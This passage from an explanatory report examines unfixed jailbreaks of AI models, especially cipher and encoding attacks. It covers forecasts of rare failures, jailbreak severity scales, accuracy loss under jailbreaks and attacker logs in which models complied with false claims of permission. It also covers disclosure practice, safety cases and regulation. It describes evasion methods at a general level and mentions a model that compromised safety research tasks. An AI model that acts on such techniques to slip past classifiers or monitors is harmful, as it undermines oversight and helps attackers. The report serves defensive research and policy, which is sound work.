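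The results also show why comparing attacks on a single try per request can be misleading. On GPT-4.1 mini, an attack that randomly changes letters did worse than a specially trained attacker on the first try, but better by the fifteenth.

Longer extrapolations are less certain. *Escaping Alignment* (2026) finds that success under repeated sampling does not follow one fixed power law, the type of curve that Feng and colleagues use, and that the shape of the curve at high numbers of tries can depend on the size of the test set. Once an attack has broken most of the requests, the curve reflects the few hardest ones more than requests in general. Feng and colleagues warn that their predictions may change if the set of requests does.

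#### From a thousand queries to a hundred thousand

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, look at a slightly different problem. A developer has tested a small number of prompts and wants to know how dangerous the worst prompt will be among the far larger number that users send. For each test prompt, Jones and colleagues estimate the probability p of a harmful answer. They take the ten highest values and fit a straight line:

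`−log(−log p) = a + b × log n`

Here p is the probability for the worst prompt expected among n prompts, and a and b define the line.

Suppose the worst of 10 prompts has a 1 in 10⁸ chance of getting a harmful answer, and the worst of 100 has a 1 in 10⁴ chance. The exponent has halved from 8 to 4, and on a straight line it halves again with every tenfold increase in prompts. The worst of 1,000 prompts would have a 1 in 100 chance, the worst of 10,000 a 1 in 10 chance, and the worst of 100,000 about a 1 in 3 chance. A developer who tested 100 prompts once each would almost certainly have seen no failures, but could still have predicted a serious failure.

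Jones and colleagues tested this on Claude models with prompts that asked about 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. When they used 900 prompts to forecast the worst of 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Over all the settings they tried, 72% were that close, but the average error was equivalent to a factor of about 50, so some of the other forecasts were far off.

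Underestimates are more dangerous than overestimates because they make a model look safer than it is. The method underestimated the risk 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method. Researchers are still working out how to score such forecasts. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) proposes a score that can penalise underestimates more heavily and still works when a forecast is zero.

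Most of these tests measured the probability of one particular harmful sentence, which takes little compute but leaves out every other way of giving the same information. In a smaller test, Jones and colleagues sampled whole answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku and checked them for a key piece of information. In that test, 75% of the forecasts were right about whether the most effective prompt would work more than half the time.

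These are good forecasts for failures that nobody had yet seen, and they could reasonably help a developer decide whether to do more testing. But a large company would have to extrapolate much further than Jones and colleagues did. Their longest forecasts covered a thousandfold increase in prompts, while going from 1,000 test prompts to a billion real ones is a millionfold increase.

#### Why an unseen encoding falls outside the forecast

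In their forecasts, Jones and colleagues assumed that users' prompts come from the same distribution as the test prompts. They did not study what happens when the distribution changes, and their simulated attackers did not adapt to the model's replies.

Small changes in wording can greatly change the chance of a harmful answer. Angell and colleagues had a language model reword 309 harmful questions in 25 ways each, without trying to make them better at eliciting harmful answers. For one question about spreading xenophobia, the estimated chance of a harmful answer from the model Phi-4 rose from about one in a million to 19%. They could still use a sample of 30% of the rewordings to forecast the worst cases among the rest. But they divided the rewordings at random, so both groups would have included versions of the same question. This made the forecast easier than it would be for unfamiliar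 questions, and much easier than for an unfamiliar code.

An encoding changes more than a prompt's wording, because it can make the prompt unreadable to the safeguards. Suppose a developer tests 1,000 prompts in ordinary English and fits the line to the ten most dangerous. Those ten results depend on how the safeguards handle text they can read. If an attacker then uses a code that the classifier can't read, the attack's success rate need not lie on the same line. It could be close to 100% if the model can read the code, or zero if it can't. Testing another million English prompts would make the line more precise, but it wouldn't show how often the code succeeds.

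The developer could include encodings in the test and count each family of codes as one attempt. If 30 families all failed, the exact version of the 3/n rule would put the ceiling at 9.5% of families. Lowering the ceiling to 1% would take about 300 families, all failing. The ceiling would hold only if the developer had picked the families at random from all those attackers might use, and nobody has a complete list of them.

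A more practical test would be to leave one family of encodings, such as Morse code, out of the sample used to make the forecast, and then compare the forecast with how often Morse code attacks succeed. If the forecast is badly wrong, the developer has no good reason to trust it for a code that no attacker has invented yet. If it is right, the developer can repeat the test with other families, preferably ones very different from those in the sample.

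## How much harm an unfixed encoding attack allows

Two encoding attacks can be equally hard to block but allow very different amounts of harm. One might get a chatbot to explain, in Morse code, a hacking technique from a beginners' tutorial. Another might get it to find unknown flaws in hospital software and write programs that exploit them. Both would count as unfixed in a retest, but only the second gives attackers anything new.

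The harm from an unfixed jailbreak depends on what the model adds to the tools attackers already have, how many tasks the jailbreak works on, how much skill it takes to use, and who can get it.

### A draft scale for severity

In July 2026 Anthropic published an early draft of a Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale, which scores jailbreaks on those four questions. Amazon, Microsoft and Google are among the companies helping Anthropic write it. The scale covers only hacking and has five levels, from CJS-0 (informational) through low, medium and high to CJS-4 (critical). Anthropic intends each level to be several times as serious as the one below. If "several" meant five, a CJS-4 jailbreak would be 125 times as serious as a CJS-1.

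Assessors score a jailbreak on four axes:

- Capability gain is how far the jailbreak takes attackers beyond existing tools, including other public models. The top score of 4 is for expert-level output, or output that greatly speeds up experts' work, with severe consequences if someone misuses it.
- Breadth is how many different targets and tasks the technique works on. A technique that works on a single vulnerability scores 0.
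- Ease of weaponization is how little effort and skill with language models an attacker needs to turn a known technique into a working attack.
- Discoverability is how easily an attacker could learn the technique. A public one gets the full score, and one that takes specialists months to find gets 0.

The assessors add up the scores to get a provisional level. If the capability gain is zero, they stop there and rate the jailbreak CJS-0, however broad or well known it is. At the other end of the scale, according to SecurityBrief UK, Anthropic's example of a CJS-4 is a publicly shared prompt that switches off safety behaviour across many offensive tasks.

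Assessors can then raise the level but not lower it. Anthropic suggests raising it if a single output is dangerous enough on its own, if the jailbreak becomes worse when combined with others, or if the jailbreak has no near-term mitigation because it exploits a basic ability of the model. This rule prevents a developer from lowering an inconvenient total, although the developer could still score the axes leniently.

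#### The Log4Shell example

Log4Shell, a flaw in a logging tool used by a huge number of Java programs, let attackers take over servers. It became public in December 2021. Anthropic imagines a jailbroken model finding the flaw then and now. The jailbreak would have been serious in December 2021, when Anthropic assumes no other tool could have found the flaw. Today every security scanner detects Log4Shell, so the capability gain from the same jailbreak is zero and its level is CJS-0.

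A jailbreak can therefore become less severe without being fixed. UK AISI estimates that open-weight models are four to seven months behind on cyber tasks, which suggests that attackers could soon get much of what an encoding attack unlocks today from a model with no safeguards. The rule against lowering a level presumably allows a new assessment when this happens. But if the same encoding also works on the developer's next, more capable model, the capability gain rises again.

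#### Scoring an encoding attack

Suppose a tester teaches a model as capable as Mythos a made-up cipher that its classifiers can't read. The breadth score would probably be high, because a cipher can carry almost any request. Ease of weaponization would also be fairly high, since a short program can do the encoding, though the score would be lower if the attack needed frequent retries. Discoverability would be 0 if the tester had needed months to find the technique and kept it secret, but it would rise to the full score if somebody posted the cipher online.

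Capability gain is harder to judge. It would be high if the model could find flaws that other models miss. But Anthropic lowers this score when only some of the outputs work and an expert has to pick them out, which could easily happen if the model makes mistakes in cipher. If the tester tried only tutorial questions, the cipher would also get CJS-0 even if it could unlock far more. Amazon's report on Fable 5 left a similar doubt, because weaker models could do the tasks in it.

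Assessors would then have to decide whether the attack lacks a near-term mitigation. The developer could probably block this one cipher within days, but an attacker could switch to another. A mitigation exists if assessors consider only the reported cipher, but if they consider encodings in general, they could raise the level of every encoding attack, which would make the levels less useful for identifying the dangerous ones. A sensible compromise would be to test the repaired safeguards on unfamiliar ciphers and raise the level only if some get through.

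### Another set of axes, and some objections

CNAS proposed its own four axes in late June. They overlap a good deal with Anthropic's.

| Question | Anthropic's draft | CNAS |
|---|---|---|
| What does the attacker gain? | Capability gain | Unlocks |
| How many kinds of request does it work on? | Breadth | Universality |
| Does it keep working through a long task? | No separate axis | Depth |
| How much skill does it take to use? | Ease of weaponization | Part of diffusion |
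| Who can get it? | Discoverability | Diffusion |

The main difference is depth, meaning how long a jailbreak keeps working. CNAS separates jailbreaks that work for a single exchange from those that last through a conversation or a long autonomous task. This matters for encodings because a model might manage one answer in cipher but drift back into plain English halfway through a long task.

CNAS's axes also cover fields other than hacking, and CNAS doesn't combine them into a single score. It wants the government to match its response to the jailbreak's severity. The options range from patching the jailbreak to checking users' identities or cutting off public access, and the government could also help protect the systems that attackers are likely to target.

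A single score can be misleading. Software companies have long rated security flaws from 0 to 10 on the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which was a model for Anthropic's scale. Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* describes how US government agencies used these scores for years to set repair deadlines. The scores didn't reflect whether anyone was exploiting a flaw or whether the affected machine was exposed to the internet. The US cybersecurity agency CISA has since replaced those deadlines with a system that accounts for more of these factors.

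Anthropic's draft has a similar gap. Its four axes don't distinguish between a jailbreak of a customer-service chatbot and the same jailbreak of an AI agent that can change a company's live systems, which is much more dangerous. Resilient Cyber also objects to AI companies owning the scale for their own models and would prefer an independent standards organisation to run it.

The discoverability axis can also understate the danger of a secret cipher. If a hostile intelligence service spends months devising one and tells nobody, the cipher scores 0, even though the people who have it are among the most dangerous. Assessors could raise the level only if they knew who had the cipher.

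### How good jailbroken answers are

An attacker who gets past the safeguards may still get a bad answer. Bad answers are hard to measure, because few people can grade instructions for a weapon, and nobody should test them. Nikolić, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Jailbreak Tax*, got around this by making models refuse harmless maths and biology questions. They then jailbroke the models and checked the answers. They defined the loss of quality as

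`jailbreak tax = (normal accuracy − jailbroken accuracy) / normal accuracy`

and counted only the questions that the jailbroken model answered. If a model normally gets 80% of answers right but only 60% when jailbroken, the tax is 25%.

The loss of accuracy varied greatly among the eight attacks. On Llama 3.1 models, an attack in which another language model keeps rewriting the prompt reduced accuracy on maths by up to 92%, while one that fills the prompt with sample conversations reduced it very little. Attacks with similar success rates could reduce accuracy by very different amounts, so a success rate is a poor guide to how useful the answers are. The researchers also tested Claude 3.5 Haiku's existing safeguards by rewording maths problems to be about subjects such as bombs. Some attacks got the model to answer more than 99% of the time, but accuracy fell by up to 26%.

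In Anthropic's 2025 public challenge, the answers that passed were also less detailed. Averaged over the eight questions, they contained about 70% as many of the expected technical details as an unguarded model's answers, according to figures in Anthropic's safeguards report. But participants moved on as soon as an answer passed, so they may have been able to get more detail with the same jailbreaks.

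#### A trial with novices

Anthropic also tested whether a jailbreak helps people who lack expertise. It recruited 24 people with scientific or technical backgrounds but no experience in biology, and gave them up to 16 hours to write a detailed plan for acquiring an infectious virus. One group of eight had only internet search. The second group also had a model with no safeguards, and the third had a model with safeguards and a tool that applied an expert's jailbreak whenever they needed it. Biosecurity specialists graded the plans.

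The group with the unguarded model did significantly better than the other two. The group with the jailbreak did about as well as the group with only the internet, even though the jailbreak group had an extra day because of technical problems. Anthropic concluded that this jailbreak greatly reduced the model's usefulness.

This trial is the most direct evidence on whether an open jailbreak leads to harm, because it measured what people could do with the answers. But with eight people in each group, it could easily have missed a modest benefit from the jailbreak. The technical problems may also have held the jailbreak group back, although Anthropic confirmed that the tool could get relevant answers. The trial tested only one jailbreak, on a 2025 model. Anthropic called the results preliminary and warned against assuming they apply to all jailbreaks.

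#### Answers in cipher

Cunningham and colleagues found that disguising the answer could cut Claude Opus 4's accuracy on science questions from 74% to as little as 32%. Later models do much better. *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested 28 jailbreaks, 19 of them using ciphers, on Claude models. Most of the jailbreaks came from experienced red-teamers. The table shows accuracy without a jailbreak, followed by average accuracy across the jailbreaks, on three of the five sets of multiple-choice questions.

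| Model | Graduate-level science | Laboratory protocols | Gene-cloning problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Haiku 4.5 | 65% / 39% | 54% / 38% | 58% / 40% |
| Sonnet 4.5 | 74% / 57% | 62% / 55% | 67% / 48% |
| Opus 4.5 | 83% / 69% | 69% / 65% | 76% / 63% |
| Opus 4.6, maximum thinking | 92% / 87% | 67% / 67% | 97% / 73% |

Across all five sets, the average tax fell from 33.1% for Haiku 4.5 to 7.7% for Opus 4.6 with maximum thinking. Nikolić and colleagues had found that larger models did not reduce the tax, but none of their attacks used a cipher. Zhu and colleagues found that Opus 4.5 could decode several ciphers that defeated Haiku, which explains part of the drop.

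A jailbroken Opus 4.6 also did better on every set than Sonnet 4.5 did without a jailbreak. An attacker can therefore get better help than a slightly older model would give, even if the jailbreak makes the answers somewhat worse.

Attackers using ciphers, however, also have to get past the classifiers, and they mostly had to accept worse answers to do so. The more capable models had little trouble with Base64 and Morse code, but these hardly ever got past Anthropic's classifier in a separate test on 25 harmful biology prompts. A few complicated ciphers got past it 52–92% of the time, but the models lost roughly a third of their accuracy when using them.

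Attackers may not always have to choose between evading the classifier and getting accurate answers, since each generation of models has lost less accuracy to ciphers than the one before. Some attacks already avoid this tradeoff. Boundary Point Jailbreaking, which leaves the question readable, got past the classifier 92–100% of the time and reduced accuracy by less than 5%.

Zhu and colleagues probably overestimate how well a cipher works in a real attack. They tried ten ways of asking each question and kept the best result. For the strongest models, the method that most often worked best was to have the model write out the decoded question first, which would expose the plain text to any classifier that checks the output. They also cite earlier research showing that models reason poorly in cipher even when they can translate it accurately, so an attacker who wants to hide the model's reasoning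 as well as its answer should expect a larger drop in performance.

#### Long tasks in cipher

The loss was larger when the model had to work through a long task. Zhu and colleagues tested a version of Opus 4.6 without refusal training on 30 biology research tasks, in which it used tools and instructed other AI agents. At first it decoded its instructions once and then worked in plain text, which a monitor could easily read. So the researchers gave it examples of working in cipher and told it to pass the cipher on to the other agents.

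The model's normal score was 58.6%. Nine jailbreaks, five of them ciphers, lowered it by an average of 40%. A simple letter shift lowered it by only 1.7%, while Morse code lowered it by 60.7%, which would leave a score of about 23%. No cipher kept the whole task hidden, because the model slipped into plain text in about a quarter to three-quarters of its turns, depending on the cipher.

These results are preliminary, and a determined attacker could probably find a better method. But they suggest that, for now, an encoding attack is more dangerous when used to get an answer in a single reply than to carry out a hacking job with hundreds of steps. This isn't true of jailbreaks in general. For example, OpenAI's best automated jailbreak of GPT-5.6 hardly affected the model's performance on long cyber tasks.

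In 2025 Anthropic counted the loss of quality in jailbroken answers as a further reduction in risk. Zhu and colleagues at the company now recommend that safety cases not rely on it. They want developers to test the particular model, jailbreak and task before assuming that such answers will be poor.

### What real attackers use

An unfixed encoding attack does harm only if somebody uses it. *Keep going bro, you've got this*, an August 2026 study by Cisco's security research group, Cisco Talos, examined prompt logs from people who had used AI for hacking and fraud. According to Axios' *Hackers' AI chat logs reveal evolving tactics* (2026), they had used products such as Claude Code, Codex, Cursor and Gemini, and had exposed the logs online by mistake.

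The researchers found no sophisticated encoding. Usually, an attacker told the model "I'm allowed to do this" and it complied. Others claimed to own the target or be in a hacking competition, or split a job into harmless-looking pieces. One attacker gave up on a model that kept refusing and switched to an uncensored one, which did the work.

The safeguards sometimes hindered users. Some models asked for proof of permission, and one repeatedly objected to helping a man who seemed to control nearly 2,000 hijacked Android televisions, but by then it had built him a basic tool for flooding websites with traffic.

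The results depended heavily on skill. Novices got tools that worked poorly and couldn't improve them, while experts built systems for finding unknown flaws. People with moderate skills could still do damage. One French-speaking attacker, whom Cisco Talos judged a fairly inexperienced programmer, assembled a list of 9,180 internet hosts and collected information from 54 of them.

Other evidence supports this. Larsen's *AI-Enabled Malware Is No Longer Theoretical* reports that Google's threat researchers saw attackers pose as students in a hacking competition. Google Cloud describes a more capable group that told Gemini to act as a senior security auditor. SecuriTricks' *How attackers are jailbreaking LLMs with CTF framing* (2026) reports that several independent attackers used similar stories, which were revealed when their wording appeared in passwords and other text that the models generated.

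This is good evidence that many attackers currently don't need ciphers. If a model will help anyone who claims to have permission, a cipher only adds work and makes the answers worse. For ordinary cybercrime, checking those claims would probably prevent more harm than blocking another encoding.

This evidence is much weaker for rare, careful attackers. Cisco Talos could study only people who had left their logs exposed, and someone who devises a private cipher is probably less likely to make that mistake. Google's researchers can likewise describe only the misuse they recognise, and a conversation in an unreadable cipher might not look like misuse. The evidence that SecuriTricks describes would also not include attacks that leave no telltale wording in their output.

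Even a perfectly random sample could miss rare cases. If researchers read the logs of 100 attackers and none used a cipher, up to 3% of attackers could still be using one. That might not matter much for fraud, but a single success could be catastrophic if it involved a biological weapon. The cases in the Cisco Talos study involve hacking and fraud, not biology.

Attackers may also change their methods as developers get better at checking claims of permission, though they would not necessarily turn to ciphers. In Zhu and colleagues' test on harmful biology prompts, the jailbreak that came closest to Boundary Point Jailbreaking relied on a false story about a government exercise. On two of the three models, it got past the classifier 84% of the time and reduced accuracy by only 10–14%, much less than the complicated ciphers did.

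## What developers should report about the remaining risk

Customers and regulators can't search for jailbreaks as thoroughly as a developer can, so they depend on the developer to tell them which ones it hasn't fixed. Developers already publish some of this information, but they spread it over several documents and describe it in terms that make companies hard to compare.

### What developers disclose now

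In its February 2026 *Risk Report*, Anthropic openly admitted that paid bug hunters and outside red-teamers had found jailbreaks that got past its safeguards against biological and chemical weapons. It had fixed "all but the most recent of these" and was still working on that one. It knew of no universal jailbreak that an ordinary internet search would turn up. Companies it had hired to search private forums and black markets hadn't found one either, though Anthropic acknowledged that they might have failed to get into the right places.

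Readers therefore know that at least one jailbreak was open in February 2026. Anthropic didn't say how many it had fixed or what kind of attack remained open. It said the repairs had taken longer than it had hoped, but not how long. The delay matters because Anthropic estimated in 2025 that a highly effective public jailbreak would be available on at most one day in every five to ten, and that estimate depended on quick repairs. The estimate seems to have held, but only because nobody published the private jailbreaks while Anthropic was fixing them.

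Anthropic also disclosed that it had stopped prioritizing offline monitoring of finished conversations because the results hadn't been "actionable enough". In 2025 it had listed this monitoring as one way it discovered jailbreaks. Readers who relied on that older argument needed to know about the change, which a company could easily have left out.

System cards, which developers publish with each new model, tend to be less direct about open jailbreaks. Anthropic wrote in its card for Fable 5.1 that it had found no evidence of a "critical severity jailbreak", and it repeated this for Claude Opus 5.5 three weeks later. Critical is the top level of the company's severity scale, so the statement would be true even if Anthropic knew of a dozen open jailbreaks one level down. The Fable 5.1 card does not include a count of open jailbreaks at that lower level.

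The card gives much better information about how hard people searched for jailbreaks. Trajectory Labs, a testing company, spent about 74 hours attacking Fable 5.1 with over 6,500 requests. It found no universal jailbreak but reported 11 possible breaks. Anthropic decided that one was work its policy allows. In the other ten, the testers had split a hacking task into pieces that each looked defensive or educational, and four of these attempts ended in a working exploit after a weaker model supplied the dangerous steps. The number of successes is 11, four or zero, depending on how success is defined. Anthropic deserves credit for describing the disputed cases, because reporting only "no jailbreaks found" would have hidden the disagreement.

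Another company, Gray Swan, ran an automated attacker on 100 harmful questions and 100 whose answers could help either attackers or defenders. It got useful information on two questions, both from the second set. Zero successes on 100 harmful questions is consistent with a true success rate of up to about 3%, but the card doesn't include this upper bound.

OpenAI described GPT-6 Astra in its safety overview as "significantly more robust" to jailbreaks than its predecessor. The overview doesn't list unfixed jailbreaks, and refusal rates appear only in the full system card. OpenAI was more informative about GPT-5.6, when it reported that UK AISI expected to find more, similar jailbreaks. From this, customers could tell that a whole class of attack probably still worked. OpenAI was similarly frank about the unverified GPT-5.5 fix.

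### What outsiders can check

In June 2026, while Fable 5 was offline, researchers at the Norwegian institute Simula compared its system card with four earlier Anthropic cards and with cards from OpenAI and Google. They did not test the models. According to their *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, outsiders cannot reproduce several of the strongest benchmark results because those results depend on Anthropic's internal tools, large computing budgets or settings that customers can't use. The researchers found similar limits in OpenAI's and Google's cards, and thought Anthropic disclosed more than either company about how its models compare with others.

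Simula's researchers objected more strongly to what Anthropic emphasized. UK AISI had found that Mythos 5 was about seven times as likely as older versions to compromise safety research tasks, and the model had also become worse at resisting planted instructions. Anthropic reported both results, but the researchers thought it had given them too little prominence under a reassuring headline. A developer could do the same with an unfixed jailbreak by mentioning it on page 57 of a system card and calling the safeguards strong in the summary.

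Irreproducible results are less of a fault in jailbreak testing than elsewhere, because anyone who could repeat the test could also repeat the attack. The practical alternative is for a few outside organisations to see the evidence and publish their opinion of it. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, did this for a different part of the February report. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* lists the evidence reviewed and points out that Anthropic's conclusion rested mainly on a survey of 16 of its own staff. A similar review of the jailbreak section would tell readers a good deal without revealing any technique.

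Such a review might also have caught a mistake in Anthropic's February report, which rated the risk from biological and chemical weapons as "very low but not negligible". The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that Anthropic raised the rating to "low" in August. From May 2025 to April 2026, a setting meant for internal use switched off the blocking classifiers on the platforms where contractors rate Claude's answers. About 50,000 people had access, and the setting also switched off the logging that would have revealed the problem.

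A statement about residual risk should list the products and groups of users it covers, including people the developer has exempted from the classifiers. In February, one life sciences company alone could have up to 10,000 exemptions. Anthropic's February report had not considered the affected platforms, where safeguards weren't running and users needed no jailbreak. Anthropic had a model search all the affected conversations and staff read the most worrying ones, and they found no clearly concerning misuse. Anthropic's trustees can order an outside review of its risk reports but, according to The Next Web, had not done so.

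Cards also go out of date. Anthropic loosened Fable 5's biology safeguards in August, two months after it published the card, so anyone who read only the card would have been wrong about what the model blocks. Anthropic keeps a dated changelog at the front of that card, with the first entries added two days after release. Developers could use a changelog like this to record every change to the safeguards and whether anyone had retested them.

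### Turning test results into a risk claim

A card can contain many test results without showing why they mean the risk is acceptable. A safety case is supposed to supply that argument. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) gives one for an imaginary developer.

A developer can start by having red-teamers attack the safeguards, then estimate how much effort it takes to get past them. The developer puts this estimate into an "uplift model", where uplift means the extra help that attackers get from AI. The model uses it to estimate how many people would still try to misuse the system and how much harm they would do. If the resulting risk is low enough, the developer can release the system. It keeps testing after release so that it can raise its risk estimate and respond when somebody finds an easier attack.

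This example of the argument uses invented numbers. Suppose 100 people a year seriously try to build a weapon, and each has a 0.1% chance of success without AI and a 1% chance with an unguarded model. The unguarded model would then add 0.9 successful attacks a year (100 × 0.9%). Suppose also that red-teamers need 100 hours to find a jailbreak, and the developer estimates that only five of the 100 people would persist that long. The guarded model would then add 0.045 attacks a year (5 × 0.9%). If the developer has set a limit of 0.1 added attacks a year, the system passes.

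An unsolved class of attack weakens the step from the red-teamers' effort to the attackers' effort. The 100 hours is the time one team needed to find one jailbreak. If encodings remain open, someone else may find a different code in an afternoon and post it online. Suppose 80 of the 100 people would use a jailbreak they could simply copy. While it works, the added risk runs at 0.72 attacks a year, 16 times the estimate. If f is the share of days on which such a jailbreak is available, the average is

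`added risk = 0.045 × (1 − f) + 0.72 × f`

This exceeds 0.1 once f reaches about 8%, or 30 days a year. If f were one day in ten, which is within the range Anthropic gave in 2025, this hypothetical developer would fail its own test.

The calculation is too pessimistic in one way, because it ignores how little a one-day jailbreak helps with a project that takes months. Anthropic relies heavily on this point in its argument, though it admits that someone might get a detailed plan in a single session and carry it out alone. But the calculation also leaves out jailbreaks that stay secret, for which f would be unknown.

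Anthropic's February report makes a qualitative safety case. The company argued that public universal jailbreaks are rare. It also considered other ways an attacker might get help, such as finding a jailbreak alone, buying one, stealing the model or misusing an exempted account, and judged each unlikely or very difficult. It was less worried about secret jailbreaks partly because many known ones exploit overlapping weaknesses, so fixing those may also block others. That is plausible for closely related attacks, but a developer would have to test whether it holds for encodings.

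The argument also depends on who is looking for jailbreaks. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, a commentary on the August report, Mowshowitz concluded that UK AISI seemed much better at finding new jailbreaks than Anthropic's other channels. Those channels include a bug bounty that pays up to $45,000 for a new universal jailbreak and had more than 100 active participants a month. If one government team regularly finds jailbreaks that these participants miss, a month in which the bounty programme finds no new jailbreaks is weak evidence that attackers have found none.

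UK AISI's *Principles for Evaluating Misuse Safeguards of Frontier AI Systems* (2025) sets out five steps for a developer:

1. State what the safeguards have to achieve.
2. Describe the safeguards that are meant to achieve it.
3. Collect evidence that they are sufficient.
4. Plan how to keep assessing them after release.
5. Explain why the evidence and the plan together justify the decision.

Developers already do a fair amount of the second and third steps. The phrases "very low" and "sufficiently minimize" cause trouble in the first, since neither specifies what result would have been unacceptable. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, made the same complaint about Anthropic's November tests for biological weapons, in which scores rose but stayed below the company's threshold. He asked what higher score would have crossed it. Developers can also move a threshold later, as Anthropic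 did in 2026 when it narrowed its definition of dangerous help with novel weapons. There may be good reasons to do so, but the public can notice the change only if the original threshold was specific.

The fourth step also matters more when an encoding attack has no known fix. If a developer can't show that its safeguards will stop unfamiliar codes, it has to show that it would notice one in use and could respond quickly.

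### What the rules require

No rule now in force explicitly requires a developer to publish a list of its unfixed jailbreaks. Several require it to disclose related information.

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI is voluntary, but companies that sign it can use it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Under its safety chapter, signatories that develop the most capable models must send the EU's AI Office a report on each one. They must describe their safeguards and the safeguards' limitations, and the safeguards are expected to hold up under adversarial pressure, such as jailbreaking. They must also update the report if they have reason to think their argument for accepting the risk no longer holds. An honest report could hardly omit a known universal jailbreak, but only regulators receive the full report. The public gets at most a summary, from which the company can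 remove sensitive details.

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect in January 2026. Large developers must publish a safety framework and, with each new model, summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments and of outside evaluators' involvement. They must also report "critical safety incidents" to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent danger to life. The definition mainly covers actual harm, dangerous loss of control and models that deceive their developers, so a universal jailbreak that a red-teamer finds and reports would not normally count. The law also bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, so a developer that called its risk very low while hiding a serious unfixed jailbreak might break the law.

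New York's RAISE Act is due to take effect on January 1, 2027. As amended, it closely resembles the California law, but it gives developers only 72 hours to report an incident. Neither law separately requires developers to disclose jailbreaks that haven't caused harm.

The White House accord may go further, but it is too early to know. Six companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, have agreed to hire outside auditors by December 31, 2026, according to Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026). The minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are not due until January 31, 2027, so the auditors may start work before they have standards to check against. It would help if those standards required each company to show its auditor a complete list of open jailbreaks. The auditor could then publicly confirm that the company's own summary was fair.

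### Disclosing a jailbreak without publishing it

Researchers who report a software flaw privately often set a deadline after which they will publish it. Google's Project Zero, for example, normally publishes a flaw after 90 days if the maker hasn't fixed it. The deadline pressures slow companies, and publication lets customers protect themselves by installing a patch or switching off the faulty program.

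Disclosure deadlines work less well for jailbreaks than for software flaws. Customers can't patch someone else's chatbot, and most of the people in danger aren't customers. The technique may also be text that anyone can copy and use immediately. If the developer has no full fix, as with encodings in general, publishing the technique after a deadline would release a working attack with no prospect of stopping the whole class. The case for keeping the technique itself private is therefore strong, at least when it gets a model to provide something dangerous that weaker models don't.

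Secrecy also has drawbacks. Other developers may not learn that their models have the same weakness, and a company that faces no publicity has less reason to hurry. The public also can't tell whether a disputed jailbreak is real. SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak* describes how a hacker claimed to have jailbroken Fable 5 shortly after its launch, and Anthropic replied that this was not a real jailbreak. An independent tester with the details could have told the public who was right without releasing them.

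Contracts can make the problem worse. People who join Anthropic's bug bounty must sign a non-disclosure agreement, so they may be unable to warn anyone if the company leaves a jailbreak open. The agreement is a reasonable protection against leaks, but it makes the company's own disclosure more important. People without such an agreement can also withhold what they find. In July 2026 Pliny the Liberator, a hacker best known for posting jailbreaks publicly, withheld a technique. Withholding a technique stops people from copying it, but the developer can fix the weakness only if someone passes on the details.

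Developers already have private channels for reporting jailbreaks. Anthropic's *Voluntary commitments* lists a reporting form, bug bounties and an email address, and Davies described UK AISI's work with OpenAI and Anthropic as finding attacks, reporting them and helping to fix them. Developers can then publish the results in general terms. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* reports that government testers found universal jailbreaks that disguised both requests and answers, partly by breaking harmful text into innocent-looking pieces. It names the class of attack and says Anthropic used the findings to improve its filters, but omits the details needed to repeat the attacks.

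The same approach would work for attacks that haven't been fixed. A developer could publish the attack's class and severity, the date it was reported and the state of the repair, and give the technique only to government testers and other developers whose models might be vulnerable. Naming an unfixed class helps attackers a little, because they learn where to look, though only slightly for encodings, which researchers have published papers on since 2023. If the class is so narrow that its name gives away the method, the developer could use a broader name until it has a fix.

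### A model statement

The statement below is for an imaginary model whose developer has fixed one encoding attack but not others. Every name and number is invented. The statement covers only help with hacking, and each upper limit is at the 95% confidence level.

| Item | Example |
|---|---|
| Version tested | Model X 3.1 with classifier release 14, in the public app and the programming interface, March 2 to 27. Excludes 300 approved security researchers, who use the model without these classifiers. |
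| What we fixed | A jailbreak that wrote requests in a one-letter shift. In new tests, 0 of 600 attempts succeeded (upper limit 0.5%). With other letter shifts, which we left out of training, 4 of 400 succeeded (upper limit 2.3%). |
| Who verified the fix | An outside laboratory, which we paid, repeated both tests on the released version. It chose the requests and published its own report. |
| Attack classes still open | Codes that a user makes up and teaches to the model. 12 of 200 attempts succeeded (6%, upper limit 10%). One universal jailbreak of this kind, reported on March 12, still works. |
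| Search effort | Two outside teams spent 320 hours and made 41,000 attempts, based on about 150 different ideas. They could see the classifiers' decisions and adapt to them. The universal jailbreak took 90 hours to find. |
| Severity of the open jailbreak | Medium (CJS-2). It works on many tasks, but an expert has to correct the answers, and we know of no public copy. |
| False positives | The fix raised blocking of ordinary harmless conversations from 0.05% to 0.08%, and of a difficult set of defensive security requests from 4% to 7%. |
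| Changes since testing | On April 3 we loosened the rules on code repair. Nobody outside the company has retested the safeguards since. |
| Conditions for withdrawal | We will send all hacking-related requests to an older model within 24 hours if the open jailbreak becomes public or if we rate any open jailbreak high or critical. We will reverse this only after an outside retest. |
| Next update | May 1, or within two days of any change to the entries above. |

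This is a much weaker claim than "the fix works", but readers can act on it. A hospital that uses Model X knows that the developer has stopped the letter shifts fairly well but not invented codes. A regulator can ask why the April change went out without a retest. An attacker learns that invented codes sometimes work, but not which code, and would still have to repeat something like the 90-hour search to find one.

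The 6% figure covers the testers' attempts and doesn't apply to someone who copies the open jailbreak, so the developer lists that jailbreak separately and treats its publication as a reason to withdraw access.

Developers may hesitate to publish such a statement if their competitors don't, because a company that searches hard for jailbreaks will have more unfixed ones to report than a company that barely looks. Customers could easily mistake the shorter list for better security. Regulators could reduce this problem by requiring every developer to report the same information, including how hard it searched.
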